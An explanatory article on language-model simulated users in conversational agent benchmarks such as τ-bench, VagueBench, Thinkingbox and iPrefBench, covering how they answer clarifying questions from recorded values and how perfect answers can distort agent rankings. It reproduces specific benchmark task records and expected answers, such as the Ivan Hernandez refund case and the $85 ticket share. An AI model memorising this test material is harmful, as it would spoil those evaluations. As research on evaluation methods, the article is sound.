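# Simulated users that answer an agent's questions from recorded values: how they work, how faithful they are, and how they distort agent scores

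## Simulated users, clarifying questions and the record behind the answers

A simulated user is a program that takes the place of the human in a test of a conversational AI system. Today it is usually a language model given a written description of a customer, patient or searcher and what that person wants. The system being tested, called the agent, talks to the simulated user as it would to a person. It often also operates software on the user's behalf, such as to look up orders, book flights or change a phone plan. The agent's score therefore depends partly on the simulated user's answers to its questions.

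Agents have to ask questions because users leave things out. A request to book a flight to Philadelphia may not include a date, a budget or the number of passengers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search*, describe a user who types "Tell me about defender" and wants an anti-spyware program, though the word could also mean a television series or a vehicle. The agent can guess, or it can ask a clarifying question to get a missing value or resolve an ambiguity. If a search engine guesses wrong, the user has to search again, but an agent that can cancel orders can do more damage.

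### Why not transcripts, and why not people

The easiest way to test this skill would be to compare the agent's next line with what the human operator wrote in a recorded conversation, but this fails when the agent asks a question the operator didn't. If the operator asked for the travel date and the agent asks for the budget, the recording contains no reply, and nobody can tell how the conversation would have continued. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani, 2022) describes the usual workaround, which is to restrict the system to a fixed list of questions with answers already collected. This tests how well a system picks from a list, one turn at a time. *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009) describes the same problem in training, where a system that learns by trying different paths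 through a dialogue needs a partner that can respond when the dialogue departs from the recordings.

Human participants can respond whatever path the conversation takes. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems on the Web*, rank controlled user studies highest for capturing real interaction, but call them costly and impossible to reproduce. Observing customers of a live service scales better, but the tester can't control who uses the service or what they want.

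Repeated runs matter because language models behave differently from run to run. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer service agents, reports a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task. Comparing five agents on a few hundred tasks, with four runs of each task, takes thousands of conversations. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one pass through its 279 tasks costs about $40 with GPT-4.1 as both agent and simulated user. The simulated user accounts for roughly six cents a task, less than a human participant would accept.

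Balog and Zhai propose using simulation in the middle of the workflow, to narrow down the candidate systems before real users test those that remain. They argue that a simulator need not be perfect if the aim is only to rank systems. That is reasonable so long as the simulator's faults lower all the systems' scores about equally.

### The parts of an interactive test

Such a test has four parts: the agent, the simulated user, the record and the success check. The record contains the values and facts written down for the task, such as names, dates, amounts and preferences. The simulated user may draw on the record, but the agent cannot see it and so has to ask. The success check, usually a program, tests after the conversation whether the agent did what the task required. The agent's success rate is the share of tasks that pass this check.

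Sierra, which builds customer service agents, released τ-bench (tau stands for tool, agent and user) in June 2024 with a retail and an airline domain. Barres and colleagues print the record of one customer from a retail task in the τ-bench family, Ivan Hernandez of San Diego, zip code 92133. He wants to know when an order will arrive. If it has not shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If he cannot cancel that item alone, he wants to cancel the whole order and get the refund on a gift card. If a gift card refund is impossible, he does not want to cancel at all. The record also lists things Hernandez does not know, including his own email address.

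The simulated user opens by asking about the delivery. A written store policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email address or by name and zip code. If the agent asks for the email address, the simulated user has to reply that it does not remember, and the agent must use the name and zip code instead. The agent then looks up the order with a software tool. If the order is still pending, the simulated user asks to remove the air purifier, which the policy does not allow, and then asks to cancel everything. Refunds for cancelled orders must go to the original payment method. If Hernandez paid by credit card, the agent has to tell him that the refund cannot go to a gift card, and the simulated user has to call off the cancellation.

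A program then compares the store's database with the state it should be in after the task. In the credit card case, the database should be unchanged, so an agent that cancelled the order fails. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer a particular fact.

A single reply from the simulated user can decide whether the agent passes. If the user had said that a refund to the card would be fine, as many real customers would, the agent would have cancelled in good faith and failed. The policy also requires the customer to confirm a reason before any cancellation, either "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake", and Hernandez's record gives neither. A clarifying question that the record doesn't answer is an out-of-record question, and an agent can end up asking one in this task just by following its policy.

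Other tasks have worse gaps in the user's instructions. *SABER* (2025), a paper on agents' errors that includes an audit of τ-bench, describes retail tasks in which the customer is told to "pay with the credit card" although several cards are on file. A careful agent will ask which one. A Princeton leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults in grading or specification. Scores on the original airline tasks therefore partly reflect these faults.

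### τ²-bench and τ³-bench

In the original benchmark, the customer can only talk. τ²-bench, which Sierra released in June 2025, added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has its own tools for operating a mock phone. In one task, the set-up program switches on airplane mode and unseats the SIM card, and the customer reports that the phone shows "No Service". The agent cannot operate the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check the settings. The simulated user then runs a tool and reports the result. Part of the record is therefore stored in the phone's state instead of in prose, and the simulated user looks up facts such as whether airplane mode is on. The final check tests whether the phone has service.

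Barres and colleagues also reorganised the written record under separate headings for the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer does not know, and how to behave. Hernandez's record above is in this format. They used a program to assemble the telecom tasks from small faults, and the benchmark uses 114 of the 2,285 resulting combinations. They also found that when the agent had to guide a user instead of operating the phone itself, success fell by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini, another OpenAI model of that year. Talking to the user is therefore a large part of what makes these tasks hard, so it matters who or what plays the user.

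τ³-bench followed Sierra's earlier releases on March 18, 2026. It added a banking domain, in which the agent must find the right procedure among 698 documents, and a voice version whose simulated callers have accents, sit in noisy places and interrupt. It also repaired many of the older tasks. The documentation of two programs for running benchmarks gives the size: 375 tasks in all according to Harbor's *tau3 bench*, and 97 banking tasks and more than 75 repairs according to EvalScope's *tau3 bench*. In the company's announcement, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the best model at release, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the banking tasks, and the best result was only 40% when the agent received the exact documents it needed.

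Newer benchmarks still use simulated users. *T1-Bench* (2026), for instance, pairs a tool-using agent with a simulated customer who has predefined goals. It covers several service domains and needs no human during a run.

### From slots and values to language models

Using a stored goal to steer a simulated user predates language models. Early simulators predicted the user's next move from the system's last one. According to Schatzmann and Young, the resulting simulated users continually changed their goal, repeated information or contradicted themselves, so later simulators stored the goal explicitly.

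*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) described a design that many later systems copied. The simulated user's state consists of a goal and an agenda, and the goal is made up of constraints and requests. In the paper's example, the constraints are three slots with values (type: bar; drinks: beer; area: central), and the requests are three empty slots for the bar's name, address and phone number. The program turns each constraint into a pending "inform" act and each request into a pending "request" act, then stacks them in order of priority with a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn the simulated user takes one or more acts off the top. The system's replies can add new acts to the stack. When the system in the example offers a wine bar, the program puts a correction on top, so the user makes it before anything else.

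In the same turn the system asks for a price range. The simulated user's goal has no slot for price, but the user then asks for something cheap. The design allows this because the goal can gain a new constraint mid-dialogue, with a probability the designer sets. (Balog and Zhai's book, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), classes simulators of this type as probabilistic, correcting the common view that they are rule-based.) Current benchmarks, by contrast, mostly instruct the simulated user to invent nothing.

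Schatzmann and colleagues used the simulator to train a dialogue system over about 60,000 simulated conversations, then tested the system with 40 people. Of 160 dialogues, 145 (90.6%) ended with a correct recommendation. This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can prepare a system for people, at least in a small domain with few slots, but it does not show whether a success rate measured with the simulator would have matched the one measured with people. A decade later, the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) still called the gap between simulator and humans the major limitation of training dialogue systems this way.

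Clarifying questions became central in research on conversational search, where a search engine may question the searcher before showing results. Sekulić and colleagues defined the simulated user's task as producing the answer a_i = f(cq_i | in, q, H) at turn i, where cq_i is the clarifying question, in is the information need written down in advance, q is the opening query and H is the conversation so far. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to generate these answers. Crowd workers who compared its single-turn answers with human ones found no significant difference in naturalness or usefulness.

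To examine the failures more closely, Wang and colleagues trained another small model on the same task and read the 360 answers that shared the fewest words with the human reference answers, a little over a quarter of their development set. In 122 of them, the model gave the wrong type of answer, such as "no" where the stated intent meant "yes". In 37, the question asked for something the intent did not contain. In one example, the searcher wanted cheat codes for PlayStation 2 games, the system asked what types of game they liked to play, and the human annotator made up the answer "Role playing." Another 112 answers were valid and differed from the human ones only in how much extra information they gave.

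By then general-purpose language models were taking over as user simulators. Terragni, Filipavicius and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, put the user's goal and a few sample dialogues in a model's prompt, which removed the need for hand-written rules and large annotated collections. Keeping the model to its goal was harder. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) left for future work several prompt changes meant to tie each reply more closely to the goal and stop conversations from ending too early.

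### Two kinds of fidelity

The failures Wang and colleagues report concern either record fidelity, which is how well the simulated user keeps to its record and instructions, or human realism, which is how closely it behaves like the people it stands for. Answering "no" when the record calls for "yes" is a failure of record fidelity. A bare "No." where another person would have added "I am looking for a software named Defender" is a failure of human realism only, because both replies fit the stated intent.

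A simulated user's reply can match the record without sounding like a person. In an invented example, the record gives May 14, 2026 as the date of a return flight, and the agent asks when the customer wants to fly back. The simulated user replies, "I would like my return flight to be on Thursday, May 14, 2026. Thank you for your assistance!" The reply has perfect record fidelity because the date is right and nothing goes beyond the question, but few people write like that in a chat window. A real customer might type "thurs" and leave the agent to work out which Thursday, or might answer "the 14th, wait, let me ask my sister". A reply can also sound like a person and be wrong, as "15th prob" would be here.

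Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, draw nearly the same distinction, between task fidelity and behavioural naturalness. They measured both on 2,000 task descriptions derived from real chatbot conversations. A conversation passed the naturalness test if at least one of three detectors, trained to tell human messages from machine-written ones, classified it as human. Language models prompted to play the user generally conveyed most of what the description specified, but the best of them, GPT-5.6-Sol, passed the naturalness test in only 10.2% of conversations. Models trained on real users' messages mostly did better on naturalness and worse on content; one ended a sample conversation before stating all its requirements. The researchers then trained a simulator with rewards for both qualities. Its conversations met the full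 set of criteria 46.2% of the time, against 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. These percentages may not carry over to customer service tests, because the tasks were requests to a general chatbot, without a store policy or a database. Most customer service tests, including τ-bench, use a prompted model, the type that stayed on task but sounded least like a person in this study.

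## How a simulated user answers from recorded values

When an agent asks a clarifying question, the simulated user has to find the answer in its record and put it into words. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has an agent operate a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps on behalf of its fictional owner, Jordan Avery. In one task, Avery says that a friend covered both tickets for a show last night and asks the agent to "send them my share". The agent has a log of Avery's past activity on the phone, but the log doesn't contain the friend's name or the amount. The simulated user's record gives the friend's name as Theo Nguyen and the share as $85.

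In the exchange Ning and colleagues print, the agent asks which friend covered the tickets, and the simulated user replies "Theo Nguyen." The agent then asks how much to send, or what the total was so it can send half. The simulated user replies "$85."

To answer a question, the simulated user reads it, matches it to entries in the record, releases the matching values and phrases the reply. If nothing matches, it has to reply in some other way. Benchmark designers assign each of these steps to a program or a language model, and they have divided them up in quite different ways.

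### Six designs

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests coding agents on 750 programming problems, each in three versions with a requirement missing or vague. A program, not a language model, plays the user and answers the agent's questions from a table. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents VagueBench, a benchmark made by removing details from real requests to a commercial AI assistant. A language model is given the removed details and reveals them according to five written rules.

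Thinkingbox, from a team largely at Microsoft, has 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for Thinkingbox's simulated user, which is the strictest of the six. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) puts more emphasis on natural conversation. Its simulated user opens with one of 2,620 deliberately vague requests, answers questions about it, and then makes two follow-up requests.

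HotpotQA-FLM, from *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025), uses trivia puzzles rather than customer service tasks. Each puzzle has one fact deleted, and the tested model can ask a single question to recover it. The answerer stands in for a knowledgeable expert and can only reply with a sentence from a stored list.

| Design | What does the matching | Vague question | Compound question | Unasked information | Out-of-record question |
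|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarEval | A program, by keyword | Fixed fallback reply | No stated rule | None, unless a trigger fires wrongly | Fixed fallback reply |
| VagueBench | GLM-5.1, by meaning | Only a precisely matching item | All matching items | Forbidden | Random stock deflection |
| Thinkingbox | GPT-5.4-mini | No separate rule | Known items, plus one question about the rest | Forbidden | "I don't know" |
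| iPrefBench | Claude Sonnet 5 | Asks what the agent means | All parts | Forbidden | Admits not knowing |
| ToolTurns | Qwen3-32B | Model's choice | Model's choice | Discouraged | May invent a preference |
| HotpotQA-FLM | Flan-T5-Base | Most likely stored fact | One fact only | Whatever else the fact contains | Most likely stored fact |

Only iPrefBench contains the ticket task. What the other designs would do with it follows from their published rules.

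### Matching the question to the record

Each entry in ClarEval's table pairs a trigger, a short keyword or phrase such as "Sort Order", with a stored reply such as "Sort in descending order". A prompted language model drafts the pairs by comparing the original problem with its vague version, and software engineers review them. During the test, a program looks for the triggers in the agent's question and returns the matching reply. The same question therefore gets the same answer in every run, and the program cannot make up a value because it can only return stored replies.

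This method's weakness is that people and agents word the same question differently. A ticket table with the triggers "friend" and "amount" would catch "Which friend paid?" but could miss "Who do I owe?" Li, Wu and Chang tested for this on 200 turns from the logs of two of the best agents, GPT-5 Coder and Claude Opus 4.1. They had another model, GPT-4o, judge from the meaning alone whether each question asked for the missing information. Its judgments matched the program's on 193 turns (96.5%). In the other seven, the program gave a stored reply to two questions that GPT-4o judged off target and missed five that it judged valid. Such misses typically came from figurative wording, as when an agent asked about "data hygiene" and the trigger was "null values" (blank entries in the data).

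Li, Wu and Chang report that the program missed a question in 2.5% of all turns, but most turns contained no valid question to miss. Of the 89 questions that the judge accepted as valid, the program missed 5.6%. That is still a low rate, but the sample came from strong agents, whose wording may match the triggers more closely than weaker agents' wording does.

VagueBench keeps the triggers but uses a language model for the matching. Its record lists each hidden item with a few trigger words and a suggested reply. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, receives the whole list in its prompt, judges whether the question matches an item by meaning, and writes the reply in the same call. For example, "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" matches a budget item whose triggers are "budget", "price" and "spending". Matching by meaning would solve the problem with "Who do I owe?", but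 nobody can list in advance which questions will match, and the same question can get different replies in different runs. Zhang and colleagues limit this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to 0.1.

In Thinkingbox, iPrefBench and ToolTurns, the model works without triggers, so clear labels in the record matter more. A Thinkingbox record for a retail customer, Taylor Brooks, lists a name and email address under "Identity" and the wish to upgrade a membership under "Intent". iPrefBench has a profile of 92 entries on Avery's habits, contacts and finances, and adds the values for the current task with labels such as "Share amount in USD". Gholami and colleagues formally define their record as slot-value pairs, but they give the simulated user only two to four keywords without labels. For a user who asks when a big game is coming up, the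 keywords are NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October. These are easy to interpret, but an unlabeled "$85" in iPrefBench's ticket task could mean either Avery's share or the price of both tickets.

In HotpotQA-FLM almost everything depends on the match. One puzzle asks when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. It comes with a sentence naming Terry Riley as the composer, and the deleted sentence gives Riley's date of birth. The answerer, a small Google model called Flan-T5-Base, chooses the likeliest reply to the tested model's question from the deleted fact, the facts already visible and an average of 39 distractors, such as a sentence about an Austrian composer. A further model then attempts the puzzle with the chosen sentence added. The score is the share of the lost performance that the question wins back:

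ρ = 100 · (R(x_r) − R(x_i)) / (R(x_c) − R(x_i))

Here R measures how well the final answer matches the correct one, x_i is the puzzle with the fact missing, x_r is the puzzle with the answerer's sentence added, and x_c is the complete puzzle. Questions from GPT-4o recovered 41.7%, and those from the smaller Llama 3 8B recovered 26.9%. A dummy that repeated the puzzle as its question recovered 22.5%. Toles and colleagues suspect that the answerer tends to pick sentences that share words with the question. If so, a tested model can earn much of its score by reusing the puzzle's words, even if it hasn't identified the missing fact. Using a language model to match questions to answers therefore doesn't guarantee that the match depends on meaning.

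### Vague, compound and repeated questions

An agent can ask a general question like "Can you provide more details?" instead of working out what is missing. If the simulated user replied with the whole record, this would be the best question in every task. ClarEval's program finds no trigger in such a question and returns the fallback reply. iPrefBench's prompt tells the simulated user to say that the question is unclear and ask what the agent means, which is closer to what a person would do and gives the agent a chance to ask a better question.

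In VagueBench, the simulated user reveals a hidden detail only if the agent's question precisely matches it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user looking for a Japanese restaurant in Palo Alto, whose hidden details are the area, a business occasion, a budget of around $120 per person and a private room. If the agent asks whether there are any requirements for the meal, the simulated user should mention only the business occasion. This looks arbitrary, since a private room is also a requirement and many people would have mentioned it. The rule makes the agent ask for each detail, but it also requires the model playing the user to make fine distinctions between exact and near matches.

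A simulated user that answers only one part of a compound question makes an efficient agent look slow. If an agent asks who paid for the tickets and how much it should send, VagueBench's rules have the simulated user give both values in one reply. Zhang and colleagues adopted this rule because they score agents partly on the number of hidden items recovered per turn, and they did not want the simulator to lower that number. HotpotQA-FLM would return a single sentence. Li, Wu and Chang do not state what ClarEval's program does when a question contains two triggers, but they credit GPT-5 Coder with settling several points in one turn, which suggests that the program returns both replies.

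The designs also differ in how they handle repeated questions. In VagueBench, the agent earns credit for each item only once. If it asks again, the simulated user says that it mentioned this earlier or repeats the value. In Thinkingbox, the record for Taylor Brooks includes an instruction to give the information again, so an agent that has lost track of a value can recover it. Repetition cannot directly inflate the score because Thinkingbox scores only the outcome of the task.

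### Information the agent did not ask for

Most of these designs forbid premature disclosure, in which the simulated user gives information from the record before the agent asks for it. If Avery had opened by saying that Theo paid and the share was $85, the task would no longer test whether the agent asks. But real people do volunteer information, so the rule makes the simulated user somewhat less realistic.

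The rule is harder to enforce with a language model than with a program. In VagueBench, Thinkingbox, iPrefBench and ToolTurns, the hidden values are in the prompt of the model that writes the reply, and only an instruction keeps them out of the reply. ClarEval's program can release a value too early only if a trigger fires by mistake, as in the two off-target cases above.

To check how well their instruction worked, Ning and colleagues read all 89 question-answer pairs from four of the agents they tested. They counted a reply as valid if the record supported every fact in it, it answered everything asked and nothing more, and the simulated user did not deny knowing something that was in the record. They judged 86 replies valid (96.6%). With so few pairs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 91% and 99%.

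One of the three failures was a premature disclosure. The agent was booking a restaurant table and asked for the date, the party size and the restaurant, and the simulated user also gave the time. An agent that had not thought to ask for the time would still have received it. The number of pairs is small because the agents rarely asked anything. Claude Opus 5 asked the most, and it averaged only 0.35 questions per task. Agents that question the user more persistently would test the instruction harder.

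ToolTurns has a looser rule. Its prompt has the model work relevant keywords into its replies as the agent asks, without giving them all at the start. If the agent asked for the friend's name, the reply "Theo got them, I owe him $85" would sound natural and might well satisfy this instruction. The agent would then not need to ask its second question.

### Wording the reply

A stored reply is the easiest kind to reproduce and check, but it cannot adapt to the question. Thinkingbox lets the simulated user word its own reply but requires it to copy names, dates, identifiers and numbers character for character from the record or the conversation. A reader can then easily detect an invented order number by searching for it in the source text.

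The copying rule also blocks simple inferences. In the ticket task, the agent offered to take the total and send half of it. If an agent asked only for the total, most people whose half was $85 would say $170. That number is not in the record, so a simulated user that obeyed the Thinkingbox prompt would have to say "I don't know".

ToolTurns continues the conversation with two prompts, called generators. If the agent asks the user a question, the response generator answers it using the keywords. If the agent declares the request finished, the follow-up generator writes a new request that builds on what the agent has said. Neither generator receives the agent's software calls or their results, because a real user would not see them. Before a message enters the conversation, a separate call to the same model checks it for eleven kinds of fault, such as repetition or ignoring what the agent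 just said. If the check finds any, another call rewrites the message.

Gholami and colleagues ran this check on 1,272 messages from an earlier set of conversations, which led to 536 rewrites. Rule-based software counted 335 faults in the messages before rewriting and 197 afterwards. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, human judges preferred the rewritten message 76 times (63.3%). Rewriting helped mainly when the original message had ignored the agent's last reply, repeated earlier messages or failed to move the task along. When the check had flagged a message as too wordy, the judges preferred the original in 14 of 19 cases, perhaps because the rewrite had cut useful content. Gholami and colleagues say the rewriting mostly changes variety and phrasing. These results give little information about whether the simulated user released the right keywords.

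They also compared two underlying models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, in 322 conversations each. A language model scored the user's messages for qualities such as realism, relevance and clarity, and the two models scored almost the same before any rewriting, at 0.858 and 0.862 out of 1. But they differed in how specific their messages were, which matters when testing clarification. Qwen3-32B made 1.98 concrete references per message, such as names or identifiers, while GPT-4o-mini made 0.98 in messages of about the same length. With GPT-4o-mini, 43.1% of messages contained no concrete reference, compared with 19.3% for Qwen3-32B. A simulated user that gives few specifics makes few statements a judge could fault, but it can also leave the agent with little information to work with.

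Gholami and colleagues applied the same scoring method to 622 human-written conversations from API-Bank, an older collection for testing tool use, and to simulated conversations that started from the same user goals. The human-written users scored 0.58 for realism and the simulated ones 0.77. The simulated conversations were longer and involved a different assistant, which explains part of the gap. Even so, the scores are poor evidence of how closely simulated users resemble people, because the method rated text written by people as less realistic than text written by a model.

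### Questions the record does not answer

Suppose the agent in the ticket task asks whether Avery wants a note attached to the payment, and the record doesn't mention a note. Thinkingbox and iPrefBench handle this with a closed-world rule, under which the simulated user may state only what is in the record or the conversation and must otherwise say that it doesn't know. Thinkingbox requires the exact words "I don't know", while iPrefBench lets the model choose the wording.

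ClarEval's program gives a reply with a different meaning: "I don't have specific requirements for that; please follow standard best practices." This is sensible when the detail is optional, and it lets the agent go ahead. But the program gives the same reply when it fails to recognise a valid question. An agent that asks about "data hygiene" is then told there are no requirements, although the table contains one. If the agent follows common practice and the hidden requirement differs, its code can fail even though it asked the right question.

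VagueBench picks at random from a pool of deflections, including "you decide for me", "I'm not sure about that" and "I haven't decided yet". The variety makes the simulated user sound less mechanical, but it also means that chance affects what a sensible agent should do next. After "you decide for me", the agent can send the money without a note, but after "I haven't decided yet", it might reasonably wait.

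In ToolTurns, the simulated user may not attribute facts to the agent or its tools unless they appeared in the conversation, but it may introduce its own preferences and constraints. For example, it could ask for a note saying "thanks for the show". Many people would answer like that, and it keeps the conversation moving, but two agents asking the same question may end up with different tasks. The answerer in HotpotQA-FLM always returns the most likely stored sentence. If none is relevant, the tested model's question brings in a distractor.

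Agents also ask questions that contain a guess, such as "Shall I send Maya $60?" Language models tend to go along with suggestions, and a simulated user that agreed with a wrong guess would make it look like a fact about the task. To guard against this, the Thinkingbox prompt includes an instruction to treat the agent's last message as a question or request, never as a source of facts. The simulated user may accept a proposal only if it is consistent with the record or the earlier conversation. Otherwise, it must ignore the proposal and ask for the missing or contradicted items. Taken literally, this is strange in the ticket task, because the simulated user already has the friend's name and the amount but would ask the agent for them, while a person would just answer that it was Theo and $85.

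When the record answers only part of a question, the prompt similarly has the simulated user give the items it has and ask one question listing the others. For example, if the record has the friend and the amount but not the text of the note, an agent that asked for all three would get "Theo Nguyen" and "85", followed by a question about the note. A good agent might then suggest a text, or the two might get into a loop of asking each other for it.

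In the check of 89 pairs, iPrefBench's simulated user got its facts wrong twice, both times on questions its record didn't cover. In both cases, the task had no hidden values, the agent asked an unnecessary question, and the simulated user made up an answer even though its prompt told it not to invent anything.

### What the rules say and what the model does

A published design specifies which values the simulated user may release and what it should do when it has none. In ClarEval, the table and the matching program also determine the replies, so anyone can work out the answer to a given question. When a language model plays the user, the prompt does not fully determine the replies, so readers need transcripts to see what the model wrote.

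Zhang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how their simulated user should handle repeated questions. In the body of their paper, they state that it deflects them without giving information, but in the appendix they allow it to repeat the earlier value. Their sample prompt includes an instruction to answer only what the agent asked, but none about releasing each item only once or handling questions that match several items. The model may follow those rules anyway, since its input includes the conversation so far, but the prompt does not ensure it.

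Zhang and colleagues also used human annotators to check the language model that identifies, for scoring, which hidden items each reply disclosed. Two annotators marked the disclosed items in 50 exchanges, and their marks agreed well with the model's, at about 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. This supports the count of disclosed items, but it does not establish that the simulated user should have disclosed them or that it withheld the others correctly. Zhang and colleagues note that their simulated user always cooperates and never gives partial answers or changes the subject, so they regard the gains they report for their trained agent as an upper bound.

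Li, Ko and colleagues audited the replies written by Thinkingbox's simulated user. They collected 19,390 generated replies from the same 1,000 task attempts from the runs of 15 agents. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, labelled a reply as ungrounded if it contradicted the evidence or made an unsupported claim that could affect the task, and debated the cases on which they disagreed. The models flagged 1,227 replies (6.33%). Two human reviewers then read 60 flagged and 60 unflagged replies without seeing the labels. Both accepted all the unflagged replies, but one confirmed only 32 of the flagged replies and the other only 30. Taken at face value, this would put the true rate nearer 3%, but 60 unflagged replies are too few to rule out errors in up to about 6% of the replies that the models passed.

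The audit could not test whether the simulated user obeyed the instruction not to take facts from the agent's last message. The software supplies that message on its own but also includes it in the conversation history, which the prompt allows as a source of facts. Li, Ko and colleagues acknowledge this, and their auditors accepted the message as evidence. A simulated user could therefore pass as grounded if it agreed to send Maya $60 because the agent had just suggested it, or if it repeated something it had invented in an earlier turn. The audit also did not cover premature disclosure.

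The share of the simulated user's replies that were flagged was 0.39% when the agent was Qwen3.6-27B and 23.88% when it was GPT-5.2, although the simulated user had the same model, prompt and tasks in both cases. The human reviewers did not check the rates for individual agents, so the exact figures are uncertain. The rates may differ because some agents ask more questions that the recorded values don't answer, which gives the simulated user more chances to invent something. Even when the average error rate is low, the simulated user may be less reliable with some agents than with others.

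## Why such answers can raise or lower an agent's score

Even if a simulated user never contradicted its record, an agent could score higher or lower with it than with people. People forget values, misread questions, lose patience and change their minds, so an agent that always gets correct answers has an easier job than it would with real customers. But people also know many things that aren't in the record, and an agent that asks about those things gets less help from a simulated user than from a person.

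### What an answer from a record takes for granted

When the agent in the ticket task asks how much to send, the simulated user replies "$85." A real customer would give that reply only if they knew the amount and understood that the agent wanted one share, not the price of both tickets. They would also have to be willing to answer after all the earlier questions, and to give the correct amount in a form the agent can use, unlike "whatever half was." Even then, they might change the amount a minute later by deciding to cover Theo's drinks as well.

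People get many answers wrong even when they have just read the facts. In Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, participants read an Amazon product description. After it disappeared, a search system asked them yes-or-no questions about whether certain terms were relevant to the product. In one version of the study, 73.1% of answers were correct, 9.6% were "not sure" and 17.3% were wrong. In another, with different participants, the figures were 78.3%, 9.5% and 12.2%. The questions were awkwardly worded, and people would probably do better when an agent asks for their own travel dates.

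Wrong answers also use up people's patience. In the version with fewer errors, the system relied on participants' answers, and they answered an average of 21 questions per product. In the other version, the system ignored their answers and used the correct ones, and they answered an average of 11.4. The share who said they stopped because they were tired was 34% when the system relied on their answers and 14% when it did not.

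*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes training an assistant to ask what was missing from a request for an image. One simulated user was patient and answered every question. Another was impatient and stopped after a randomly drawn number of questions, on average about two thirds of those allowed. An assistant that asks good questions loses more when the user stops answering, so training raised the share of missing details it recovered by 50.6 percentage points with the patient user but by only 40.7 with the impatient one.

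The researchers then had 76 people describe a photograph to the trained or the untrained assistant and answer up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The median was three answers. People answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the untrained one, perhaps because they stopped once they felt they had said enough. A randomly drawn limit can't reproduce this difference, because the limit doesn't depend on what the assistant asks.

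Some benchmarks let simulated users compromise on their preferences. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a simulated shopper or traveller may accept a second choice, but reveals this only after the agent reports trouble with the first. The second choice is also in the record, so the simulated user changes its mind only in ways the designers planned. *Beyond expert users* (2026) questions whether shoppers start with settled preferences, and argues that agents should help people form them.

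### A simple model of unreliable answers

Let c be the probability that an agent completes a task once it has all the right answers, n the number of answers it needs from the user, and r the probability that each answer is right. If errors are independent and the agent can't recover from them, its success rate is

c · rⁿ

A simulated user that always answers correctly from a complete record sets r = 1, so the test measures only c.

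In this illustrative example, agent A has c = 0.90 and asks four questions. Agent B has c = 0.80 but looks up most things in the customer's account and asks only one.

| Probability that an answer is right (r) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

With perfect answers, A leads by ten points. At r = 0.9, A's success rate is 0.90 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.59, and B's is 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72. The ranking reverses when r falls below about 0.96, where r³ = 0.80/0.90. If real customers are less reliable than that, a company that chooses by the simulated score will pick the agent that serves them worse. Balog and Zhai argue that an imperfect simulator can still rank systems, but their argument doesn't apply here because error-free answers raise A's score far more than B's.

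### Errors that cluster, and agents that recover

The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If one customer in ten answers every question wrong and the other nine answer every question right, r is still 0.9, but A succeeds in 81% of conversations and B in 72%, so A keeps its lead. Error rates varied between people in the study by Zou and colleagues, and a couple of participants gave a high share of wrong answers.

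Error rates varied even more between questions, and there were a few questions that participants almost always got wrong, possibly because those questions were ambiguous. So r also depends on what the agent asks and how clearly it asks. If a simulated user understands every question, clear wording doesn't raise an agent's score.

The other assumption is that the agent can't recover from a wrong answer. Suppose A reads the values back before acting, and customers catch 80% of their own mistakes. The chance that each value is right rises from 0.90 to 0.98, and A's success rate rises from 0.59 to 0.83. A then beats B again, even if B also reads the values back and reaches 0.78. In a test with r = 1, reading the values back corrects nothing and only makes the conversation longer. A benchmark that penalises extra turns would therefore lower an agent's score for a habit that helps with real customers.

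People may catch far fewer mistakes than that. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people reviewed an assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Some of the recommendations broke a requirement in the participant's instructions. The half who first answered two clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the recommendations than the others and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. Their recommendations were also tailored to their answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the tailoring.

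In a pilot with 21 people, only six noticed a broken requirement and one noticed a factual error. These were the assistant's mistakes, and people may be better at spotting their own. If customers caught their own mistakes at the six-in-21 rate, A's success rate would rise to 0.67, still below the 0.72 that B reaches without a read-back.

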